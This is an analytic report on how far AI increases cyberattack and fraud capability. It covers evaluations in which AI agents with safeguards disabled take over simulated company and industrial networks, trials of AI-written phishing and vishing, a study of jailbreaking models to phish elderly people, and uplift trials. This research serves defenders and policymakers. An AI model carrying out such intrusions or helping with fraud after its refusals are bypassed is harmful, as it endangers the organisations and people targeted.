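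Imitation traffic can be possible to send and still be useless for the attack. Someone who wants to copy 5 gigabytes from the accountant's laptop without exceeding its usual 50 megabytes a day needs 100 days. Flooding a website with requests is even harder to disguise, because the attack only works if the volume is abnormal. Lin and colleagues addressed part of the problem by leaving the features that make each attack work unchanged. But they altered records in a dataset and did not show that anyone could send the matching packets.

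An attacker would also need the detector's verdicts, which the LLMs in the TrojanGYM experiment had too. A real company's detector sends alarms to the company, so the attacker may learn of them only by losing access.

No publicly documented attack appears to have used a generative model to disguise traffic in this way. As with hardware, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, but attackers also have little reason to do so. They can send their data through a popular legitimate service, as the malware that Akamai found did with AI services, so that it blends in with the traffic of the service's real users.

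### Scanning

Generative AI adds little speed to scanning a network, because conventional scanners are already fast. By 2013 a single computer could check all 4.3 billion addresses in the older internet numbering system in under an hour. Scanners also identify many devices automatically by comparing their replies with a list of known replies.

A model could be more useful for replies that match nothing on the list. It might recognize that a login page in an unfamiliar language belongs to a heating controller, or pick out the few interesting machines from thousands of results.

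Owners can use models in the same way. AISI had models and coding agents examine its own cloud platform, and the models and agents found real misconfigurations in a limited time. Methods that took more human effort, such as having a person work alongside the agent, gave clearer and more useful results. An outsider who knew less about the platform would probably have learned less from the results.

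### From one machine to a whole network

An intruder who has entered one machine usually has to reach others, because the valuable data is somewhere else. In 2017 the attackers who broke into the credit agency Equifax moved through several machines and took the records of about 147 million people. This kind of attack is hard for an AI agent because it has to remember what it has found, choose where to go next and recover from mistakes.

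*Incalmo* (2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University with Anthropic, tested whether LLMs could attack 40 simulated networks. Leading models largely failed on their own, even with the best techniques then available. The researchers then had the model choose a general task, such as searching a machine for useful data, and added software that translated this into commands. With this help, the system reached the critical data in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

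The software mattered more than the size of the model. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, succeeded in most of the networks when it had the software. This suggests that models of the time could plan an attack reasonably well but made too many errors carrying it out.

It also means that the 37 successes are partly due to the specialists who wrote the software. But they only had to write it once, and anyone with a copy can reuse it. The agentic offensive frameworks that attackers have since adopted are attractive for the same reason.

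### The first models to finish a range

By spring 2026 the best models could complete long attacks on simulated networks without human guidance. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small company network, runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

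A small gain in reliability at each step makes a large difference over a long attack, which is why models can fail at such a range for years and then suddenly finish it. If each of the 32 steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, with no retries, a model would complete the whole attack in about 3 per cent of runs. At 96 per cent per step, it would do so in 27 per cent of runs, and at 98 per cent, in 52 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others.

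Within weeks AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three in April. With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview had a more striking result on Cooling Tower, the 7-step industrial range, which it finished in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In April Mythos Preview had got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing parts before reaching the industrial equipment.

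Industrial networks no longer seem to be much of an obstacle to AI agents. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. Working on systems they had not seen before, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. A working factory would have its own staff and safety systems, which might stop an attack that succeeds in a laboratory.

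Test results also depend on the computing budget. UK AISI found that performance on its first two ranges rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain. The gains had not levelled off at the largest budgets tested. In work with the security company Irregular on other cyber tasks, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Some solved tasks that no model had solved before. Older reports that a model cannot do something may therefore only mean that the testers set the budget too low.

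AISI estimates the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, even on a deliberately small budget. AISI had only six tasks that long, so it could no longer determine the models' limit.

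### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, antivirus-style software on the machines, and a special computer for administrators, according to Zorz. The NCSC reviewed the design.

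AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models could discover their own way through a network whose design experts had already checked. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier test networks but not in this one. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the network's research section. They had no advice on how to do this, no passwords and no internet access.

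| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run, which many headlines used and which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

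The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can try again for another $168.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear than the table makes it look. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, according to AISI, the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. It also says some coverage wrongly compared the model's five hours with the five months people spent building the range, not attacking it. There is no published time for human attackers on Zero Energy, and AISI cannot quantify how much harder it is than The Last Ones.

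GPT-6 Astra also did well on other tests, but it did not succeed every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent on a set of full attack scenarios, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of challenges, which involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of those in the "hard" category, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy may therefore be partly due to that network, and a different hardened network might have resisted the model more often.

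### Safeguards off

AISI tested all three models without the protections that make them refuse or limit help with hacking, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the results show. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack like the one on Zero Energy would also require the model to keep helping for many hours while OpenAI monitored the account.

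OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, and offers a more permissive version of the model only to approved security users. According to Thesis9, one criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support the rating.

Safeguards reduce the danger to a real company from people who rent the model, but not from an attacker who steals it or who later obtains an open-weight model of similar ability and removes its restrictions. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. A later measurement showed a narrower gap, but it covered capabilities only up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the more recent jumps after the same delay.

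### No active defenders

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders, so an agent could set off alarms without anyone investigating or responding. In a well-run company, a security team might disconnect the affected machine or reset passwords, and the agent would have to start again.

How much this would help attackers depends partly on speed. Suppose a security team has a 10 per cent chance each hour of noticing and removing the intruder. This number is invented, and a real team's chances would vary with the time of day and how much noise the agent made. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would then finish undisturbed about 1 per cent of the time. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would do so 20 per cent of the time, and that model's fastest run 57 per cent of the time. The improvement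 between the two models looks minor in a test without defenders, but it could matter a great deal on a defended network.

An agent with information about the defenders might also slow down or avoid actions likely to cause an alarm, and nobody knows how much this would reduce its success.

Many organisations have no security team on duty at night, and some have none at all. For them, the absence of defenders is fairly realistic. Most of their networks are also less well secured than Zero Energy was.

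### A head start from a setup error

AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network. A mistake in the network's configuration let them reach internal systems from the beginning, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI treats the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold.

The runs are therefore poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company from the internet, but much better evidence of what could happen after an employee's laptop has been compromised. Many real intrusions start that way. In the Huntress case, for example, the attacker logged in with stolen credentials.

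The error also makes it less accurate to describe Zero Energy as a hardened network, though such errors are realistic. Specialists built the range and experts reviewed the design, but a serious mistake still got through. Ordinary companies change their networks every week with far less scrutiny, so some presumably have mistakes just as helpful to an intruder.

### Other differences from a company's network

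Zorz reports that AISI had to switch off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials because it did not work properly in the simulation. This may have made the models' task easier, since their goal was to recover an administrator's credential. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company that installs updates promptly would be better protected, but many companies are further behind.

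The network was small and had no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. It also had no real users, who might have chosen weak passwords or left keys in shared folders. An attacker would have had fewer places to search, but also fewer opportunities. It is hard to say whether these differences made Zero Energy easier or harder to attack than a typical company.

### The missing test

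AISI plans to run a new version of Zero Energy with two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. This should show how much the setup error helped. If GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeds from outside in nearly every run, companies could no longer assume that a well-secured perimeter will keep such a model out.

The larger uncertainty is how defenders would affect the results. AISI has said since April that it wants to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. The most useful experiment would test both starting points with and without a security team. The team should not know when an attack will begin, and a run should count as a failure if the team removes the agent before it reaches its goal. AISI could also switch the missing Windows protection back on and have professional human attackers attempt the same network, for comparison with the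 models.

With 12 runs in each condition, the model fees would be about $8,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The defenders would cost much more. They would have to cover 24 runs, or about 370 hours in total if each run lasted as long as the median, and AISI would need several teams because a single team would soon learn to recognize the agent's attacks. Separate runs using the public version of the model, with its safeguards on, would show how much of the dangerous capability is available to ordinary customers.

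## People: phishing, cloned voices and automated scams

The stolen passwords that let intruders into a network often come from phishing, which can also trick people into opening malicious files or sending money. Most phishing attacks send the same message to thousands of people. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, for example by mentioning their current project. Voice phishing is done by phone.

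Whether AI makes phishing messages more persuasive or only cheaper to produce affects who is at risk. More persuasive messages would put even careful people in more danger. If the messages are only cheaper, the main change is that criminals may now send tailored ones to people who were never worth the time to research.

### The price of a tailored message

In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a different message for each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament. Each message cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell calculated that with Claude, 1,000 messages would cost $10 and take less than two hours.

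Hazell did not test the messages on the MPs, so the study measured what they cost but not whether they worked. Hazell also argued that once research on targets is nearly free, it becomes profitable to send tailored messages to ordinary people. Attackers who have to research every target by hand choose the few richest or most powerful people, because only they are worth the effort.

### Trials with phishing emails

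Many people clicked on test phishing emails before LLMs could write them. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), 741 of 1,350 students (55 per cent) clicked, and the rates for the three emails ranged from 42 to 78 per cent. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an older experiment with 7,225 undergraduates in which the average click rate was 13.3 per cent, but the rate for a message about course registration was 37.3 per cent. A click rate for AI-written emails therefore means little unless similar people received other emails at the same time for comparison.

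Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, has run several trials comparing phishing emails written by AI with those written by people. Human writers did better in the first, which had 112 participants and took place in 2023. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 44 per cent of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with up to 79 per cent for emails that people had written using psychological techniques.

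A year later the difference had apparently disappeared. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people recruited around universities to four groups. The click rate was 12 per cent for an adapted spam message and 54 per cent for an email written by human experts. It was also 54 per cent for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person could edit.

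This is weaker evidence than it looks that AI had caught up with experts. Each group had about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 73 per cent. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The participants had told the researchers what they studied, and they expected marketing emails based on it, which probably made them less suspicious of tailored messages.

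A larger trial at a university, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), tested emails like those an attacker might send after taking over an account inside the organisation. AI-written emails did about as well as human-written ones, and 12.7 per cent of the 684 people who received them clicked. Click rates depended heavily on the email's subject. An AI-written email on a timely subject got clicks from 17.6 per cent of recipients, while another on a common phishing theme got a click from only one of 216.

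For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, of whom 12 (11 per cent) clicked. Reuters, which worked with the researchers, reported that only five of the nine emails tested drew any clicks (Carrier Management, 2025). The trial had no human-written emails for comparison. It also does not show that older people are harder to fool than the students who clicked more than half the time in 2024, because the older volunteers received different and much less personal emails.

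Czybik and colleagues ran the largest trial of tailored phishing emails so far, testing all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. AI models looked up public information about employees and wrote individual emails to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher wrote another 100 by hand using the same kind of information. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
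|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate. However, only people with public information online could receive a tailored email, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. As a check, about 600 people with public information were assigned generic emails, and they clicked more often than other recipients of generic emails. Their click rates averaged about 7 per cent for the AI's generic email and 5 per cent for the human-written one. Compared with these rates, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. That is still a substantial effect, but the estimate is rough because each part of the check included only about 100 people.

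More information about a recipient did not make the AI's emails more effective. Among the third of recipients with the most material online, only 6.3 per cent clicked, about half the rate of the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles vaguely, but they used the few facts in short ones. A person given the same material did much better, which suggests the models were poor at choosing what to mention.

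Those models were small enough to run on the researchers' own computer and were well behind the best of 2026. The employees had also received security training and knew that a phishing exercise was coming. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, argues that click rates would probably be higher elsewhere. The university let the emails past its spam filter, which made the trial easier than a real attack in one respect. This seems to have mattered little, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran them through it.

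The email trials show that AI can persuade more people than a generic message does. It did about as well as a skilled human writer in the small 2024 trial and far worse in the large 2026 trial.

### From a click to a loss

A click shows that the email reached someone who read it and was trusting or curious enough to follow a link, but not that they would have typed in a password. In the 2024 university trial, 87 people (12.7 per cent) clicked on the AI-written emails, but only 35 entered any data on the page that followed. If an attacker needs a password, the click rate in that trial overstates success by a factor of about two and a half.

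Even a stolen password may not lead to a loss, because the account may require a second check or a bank may stop the payment. One of the people who clicked in the trial with older volunteers, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

Questionnaires are even less direct evidence of losses. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for example, asks people to judge AI-written messages containing increasing amounts of workplace detail and to say what they would do. Their answers can help explain why a message seems convincing, but people who know they are judging messages pay more attention than people clearing their inbox.

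Clicks are still useful for comparing two emails if about the same proportion of clicks on each leads to a loss. That proportion could differ, because someone who clicks on a generic message about a password expects to enter one, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation may be puzzled by a login page.

### More persuasive or just cheaper?

Czybik and colleagues published both costs and click rates, so AI's effects on the two can be compared. They spent roughly $120 producing about 4,000 tailored emails with AI, or about 3 cents each. Their human writer needed seven minutes per email, which would cost about 64 cents at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used in their own calculations.

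| Who tailors the emails | Cost per email | Emails for $120 | Click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $0.64 | 188 | 24.2% | about 45 |
| AI | $0.03 | 4,000 | 10.4% | about 416 |

With AI, the criminal sends 21 times as many emails because they cost less. Each email is 57 per cent less likely to get a click, so total clicks rise about ninefold, and the whole increase comes from the lower cost. If every click is worth the same, total harm also rises about ninefold.

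A criminal who used to send generic emails, by contrast, gains from the higher click rate of tailored ones, which is 1.5 to 2 times as high in the fairer comparison. AI does not let this criminal send many more emails, because generic ones already cost almost nothing. Most phishing is generic, so many attackers may be in this position. AI gives them more persuasive messages only because they could not previously afford to have a person write tailored ones.

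Large campaigns also have limits. The criminal needs 4,000 suitable targets and enough time to exploit 416 clicks. A large campaign is also easier to notice, and one employee's report can lead the security team to remove similar emails from everyone's inbox. Czybik and colleagues point out that a filter could have recognised their campaign by its sender names once someone had spotted the pattern.

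Heiding and colleagues also concluded that cost matters most. Researching and writing an email to one person by hand took them about 34 minutes, while the automated system did it for about four cents. Checking and editing the AI's emails took time and hardly improved the click rate, so the fully automated version was always the most profitable in their model. The 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, estimates that AI increases profit by up to 50 times for large campaigns.

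That figure depends on a guess about how often a click leads to money. The researchers lacked data on fraud, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing, with a middle estimate of 2.35 per cent, and assumed a payoff of $136 per victim. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. With the middle estimate, an attacker would need to target about 10,000 people to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system. That would discourage one-off fraudsters unless somebody else had already built the software.

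INTERPOL (2026) gives a much lower figure, stating that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Either figure could be right even if AI doesn't fool a larger share of people, because profit also rises when costs fall.

### Phone calls and long conversations

Voice phishing is harder to scale than email because a human caller can talk to only one person at a time. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) replaced the caller with a system that combined an LLM, speech recognition and an artificial voice. The system called 240 people playing employees of an invented company, and 52 per cent of them revealed information they were supposed to protect.

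The researchers varied how much the participants knew about the danger. Of those who received no warning, 77 per cent revealed the information, compared with 33 per cent of those who received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The disclosure rates are probably higher than in real life, because participants lost nothing by giving away an invented company's secrets. The trial shows that calls can be automated cheaply, but it did not test whether AI callers are more persuasive than human ones.

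*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether listeners could distinguish AI-generated from human voices, using only the opening of scam calls. The clips made no request, so the experiment did not measure whether listeners would comply. People may be fooled by a voice without doing what it asks, or comply while suspecting that it is artificial.

The best evidence that AI might be more persuasive than a person comes from text conversations. In romance baiting, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the friendship for a week. Each of 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app.

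The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants, compared with 18 per cent for the human partners. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. Some briefly suspected the truth, but nearly all accepted the AI's denials and its excuses for mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name.

Ten people agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's, so the result rests on a difference of six people. The AI recommended a productivity app, while the humans recommended a puzzle game, which some people would refuse whoever suggested it. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work. They lacked a professional fraudster's experience and incentives. An AI that never gets bored may well be better company than they were, but it has not yet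 been tested against an experienced fraudster.

The participants had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas many real victims stop replying within the first few messages. The trial therefore did not test the early stage, when a scammer loses most people, or the final stage, when the victim has to hand over money.

### Cloned faces and voices

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call where everyone else, including the chief financial officer and several other colleagues, was fake. The employee then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

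Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video from public recordings of the real executives. The fake colleagues mostly gave instructions, with little conversation. The technology did not have to be especially good, because it only had to overcome the employee's distrust of a written message. The employee accepted the familiar faces as confirmation.

The case is strong evidence that cloned faces can defeat a check people used to rely on, but we can learn little from it about how often this happens. Criminals have also long stolen large sums by impersonating executives in plain emails. A firm can protect itself without detecting the fake, for example by calling the executive back on a known number or requiring a second person to approve large transfers.

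North Korea has used AI to help place workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. Its government takes most of their pay. In July 2024 the American security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The application photo was a stock picture altered with AI. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and the company's security team isolated it.

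Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the work. Without it, some apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English. North Korea used to spend years training such workers, which limited how many it could send, and AI removes that limit. Claude looks like a large help to people with little skill, because it helps them keep the job as well as get it.

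However, the scheme did not depend on AI. An American woman pleaded guilty to hosting laptops for North Korean workers, whom she had helped get jobs at more than 300 US companies. Her operation brought in over $17 million and ran from 2020 to 2023, mostly before ChatGPT existed.

### Losses that victims connect with AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was its first annual report to list AI-related losses separately. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the total as $893 million from 22,364 complaints, about 2 per cent of all complaints received in 2025.

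A case counts as AI-related if the complaint mentions AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI acknowledged that this might understate both the number of cases and the losses. The news site SecureWorld (2026) calls the total a minimum, and the breakdown by type of fraud supports this. In the table below, business email compromise means impersonating an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The overall losses come from the FBI's own summary.

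| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that refer to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million |

Only about 1 per cent of losses from business email compromise were reported as involving AI. This is probably an undercount, because victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used a chatbot to write or translate a message. A victim may realise that a voice was cloned once the real person denies having called, but fluent text doesn't reveal whether a chatbot helped to write it.

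Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress accounted for a little over $5 million in losses, although many warnings about AI fraud feature cloned voices. Arup lost about five times as much in a single fraud, so a few large cases can greatly change the totals for impersonation from one year to the next.

The classification can also include frauds that didn't use AI. A victim might mention AI because the fake investment claimed to use it for trading, or because they assume that any convincing fraud now involves it. Even when a victim correctly identifies AI, the fraud might have succeeded without it. The $893 million is the amount lost in frauds that victims connected with AI, which may be more or less than the amount lost because of AI.

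The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. About 70 per cent of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, in which victims tend to lose large sums with or without AI, so the higher average does not show that AI doubles what a victim loses. Victims' age may also contribute to the difference. AARP, an American organisation for older people, attributes $352 million of the AI-related losses to people aged 60 and over, who also lost the most to online crime in general.

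### Cheap labour and working scripts

Organised fraudsters had found a way to keep costs down before LLMs arrived. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run compounds where thousands of people, many of them trafficked, send messages under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust, often by copying and pasting from scripts.

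Insiders told the researchers that cost was the main obstacle to automating the syndicates' scams, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paid access to AI models. In the email calculation, if the human writer's time had cost 60 cents an hour instead of $5.47, each click would have cost the same as with AI, and at any lower wage the human would have been cheaper. A romance scam takes weeks of conversation instead of one email, so the AI also costs much more.

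But the syndicates did use AI. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about it, and all of them said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to improve their style, draft replies and write to victims in languages they didn't speak. Some operations were testing whether it could help one worker handle several conversations at once. The researchers found no scam that AI ran from beginning to end, and senior staff kept the final stage, in which the victim pays, for themselves.

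Cheap labour explains why syndicates kept their workers, but AI may still have helped them. A worker who can use it to write good Spanish or Arabic can reach victims whom the old scripts could not. The balance of costs could also shift quickly towards AI as models become cheaper, or if police raids make it harder to keep hundreds of captives in one building.

Fraudsters without compounds of captive workers stand to gain more from automation than the syndicates that have them. They never had enough workers to spend weeks talking with each victim, and AI offers them something close to that capacity. They may not have to build the tools themselves. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, reports that the syndicates increasingly act as service providers and sell their fraud tools to other criminals.

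## Trials that compare attackers with and without AI

Some trials have tested attackers, whereas the phishing trials tested how victims respond to AI. The trials of attackers gave some people an AI model, withheld it from others and set everyone similar hacking tasks. This is the most direct way to measure how much AI helps attackers, because the researchers observe the success rates both with and without AI instead of guessing one of them.

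### Why a benchmark is not enough

A benchmark measures how a model performs alone, but a person using the same model may ask the wrong question, fail to recognise a good answer, or be unable to act on an answer they understand.

Research in biology shows that a model's test score can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. In a later trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work for eight weeks, some with LLMs and some with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 per cent of the LLM group completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

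Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't can also mislead. In a hypothetical contest, strong hackers solve 80 per cent of the challenges and weak ones 40 per cent, and AI makes no difference to either. If three-quarters of the AI users are strong but only a quarter of the others are, the AI users will solve 70 per cent on average and the others 50 per cent, a 20-point gap that arises only because strong hackers were more likely to use AI.

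In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI, so skill, experience and motivation tend to balance out between the groups. The balance may be imperfect, especially in small groups, so researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. If it would do so less than 5 per cent of the time, they usually call the difference statistically significant.

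Trials have weaknesses too. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on such studies. Real attackers don't volunteer, so researchers recruit students or professionals, who have different motives. People in the control group can cheat by opening a chatbot. The AI may also change. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had started to refuse more requests after an update.

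### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's assessment of the security risks of its Llama 3 models, includes an early trial with 62 volunteers. All were Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. They had an hour to take over a practice machine with only a search engine, then another hour to take over a different machine with a search engine and a Llama 3 chatbot. The chatbot had no safeguards, and the volunteers had to copy its suggestions into the command line themselves.

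Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the machine to gaining full control of it. The 31 novices completed 32 phases without the chatbot and 39 with it, out of a possible 124 each time. That is 22 per cent more, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about a third of the time. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the chatbot, a difference that chance would produce even more often. No novice gained full control of a machine in either the hour with the chatbot or the hour without it.

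The researchers randomized which machine each person attacked first, but everyone used the chatbot in the second hour, so some of the novices' improvement could have come from an hour's practice. People may also have been held back in the second hour, because some sessions ran late and may have clashed with meetings, and one volunteer waited for the chatbot to finish its long answers so that the researchers would have a complete record. It is hard to say whether practice or these delays had the larger effect.

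The volunteers' opinions were more favourable than their results. Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts felt that they had learned faster or more efficiently with the chatbot, but people's ratings of it were almost unrelated to how much time they had saved. Surveys that ask hackers whether AI helps them are therefore weak evidence of uplift.

### RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025

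RAND's trial, which UK AISI commissioned, was larger and assigned AI access at random. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants attempt challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all among the leading models of 2025.

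The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps towards a complete attack. Participants had eight hours. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and most differences in completion were not statistically significant. The table shows the clearest signs that AI helped.

| Difference with AI | Novices | Technically trained participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
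| Speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the chatbot seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. This kind of help can get more people started without producing many more completed attacks.

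Refusals also reduced the help people got. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured what ordinary customers could get from a chatbot with its safeguards on, so it may underestimate the help available to somebody with an unrestricted model. Meta's volunteers used a model without safeguards and still showed no clear gain, but that model was older and weaker.

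### Could 18 points be luck?

To see how uncertain the result for novices is, imagine that half of RAND's participants were novices. There would then be about 40 novices with AI and 40 without. If about 30 per cent of them finished the easiest chain, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points

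The square root contains two terms because luck affects both groups. With this margin, a measured gain of 18 points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 38, so AI might have made no difference or a very large one.

The evidence that novices gained more than trained people is weaker still. It depends on the difference between an 18-point gain for novices and a 5-point gain for trained people, and both figures are uncertain. If the trained groups were as large and as successful as the novice groups, the margin of error on that 13-point difference would be about 28 points. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence on this question as limited. A trial would need roughly 100 novices with AI and 100 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 18-point gain.

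The speed figures also cover only the people who finished, so they do not compare the full groups that were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they were probably slow and would have made the AI group's average time longer. The true gain in speed could then be larger than 2.2 times. It could also be smaller, since a few unusually quick people can change an average that covers so few finishers.

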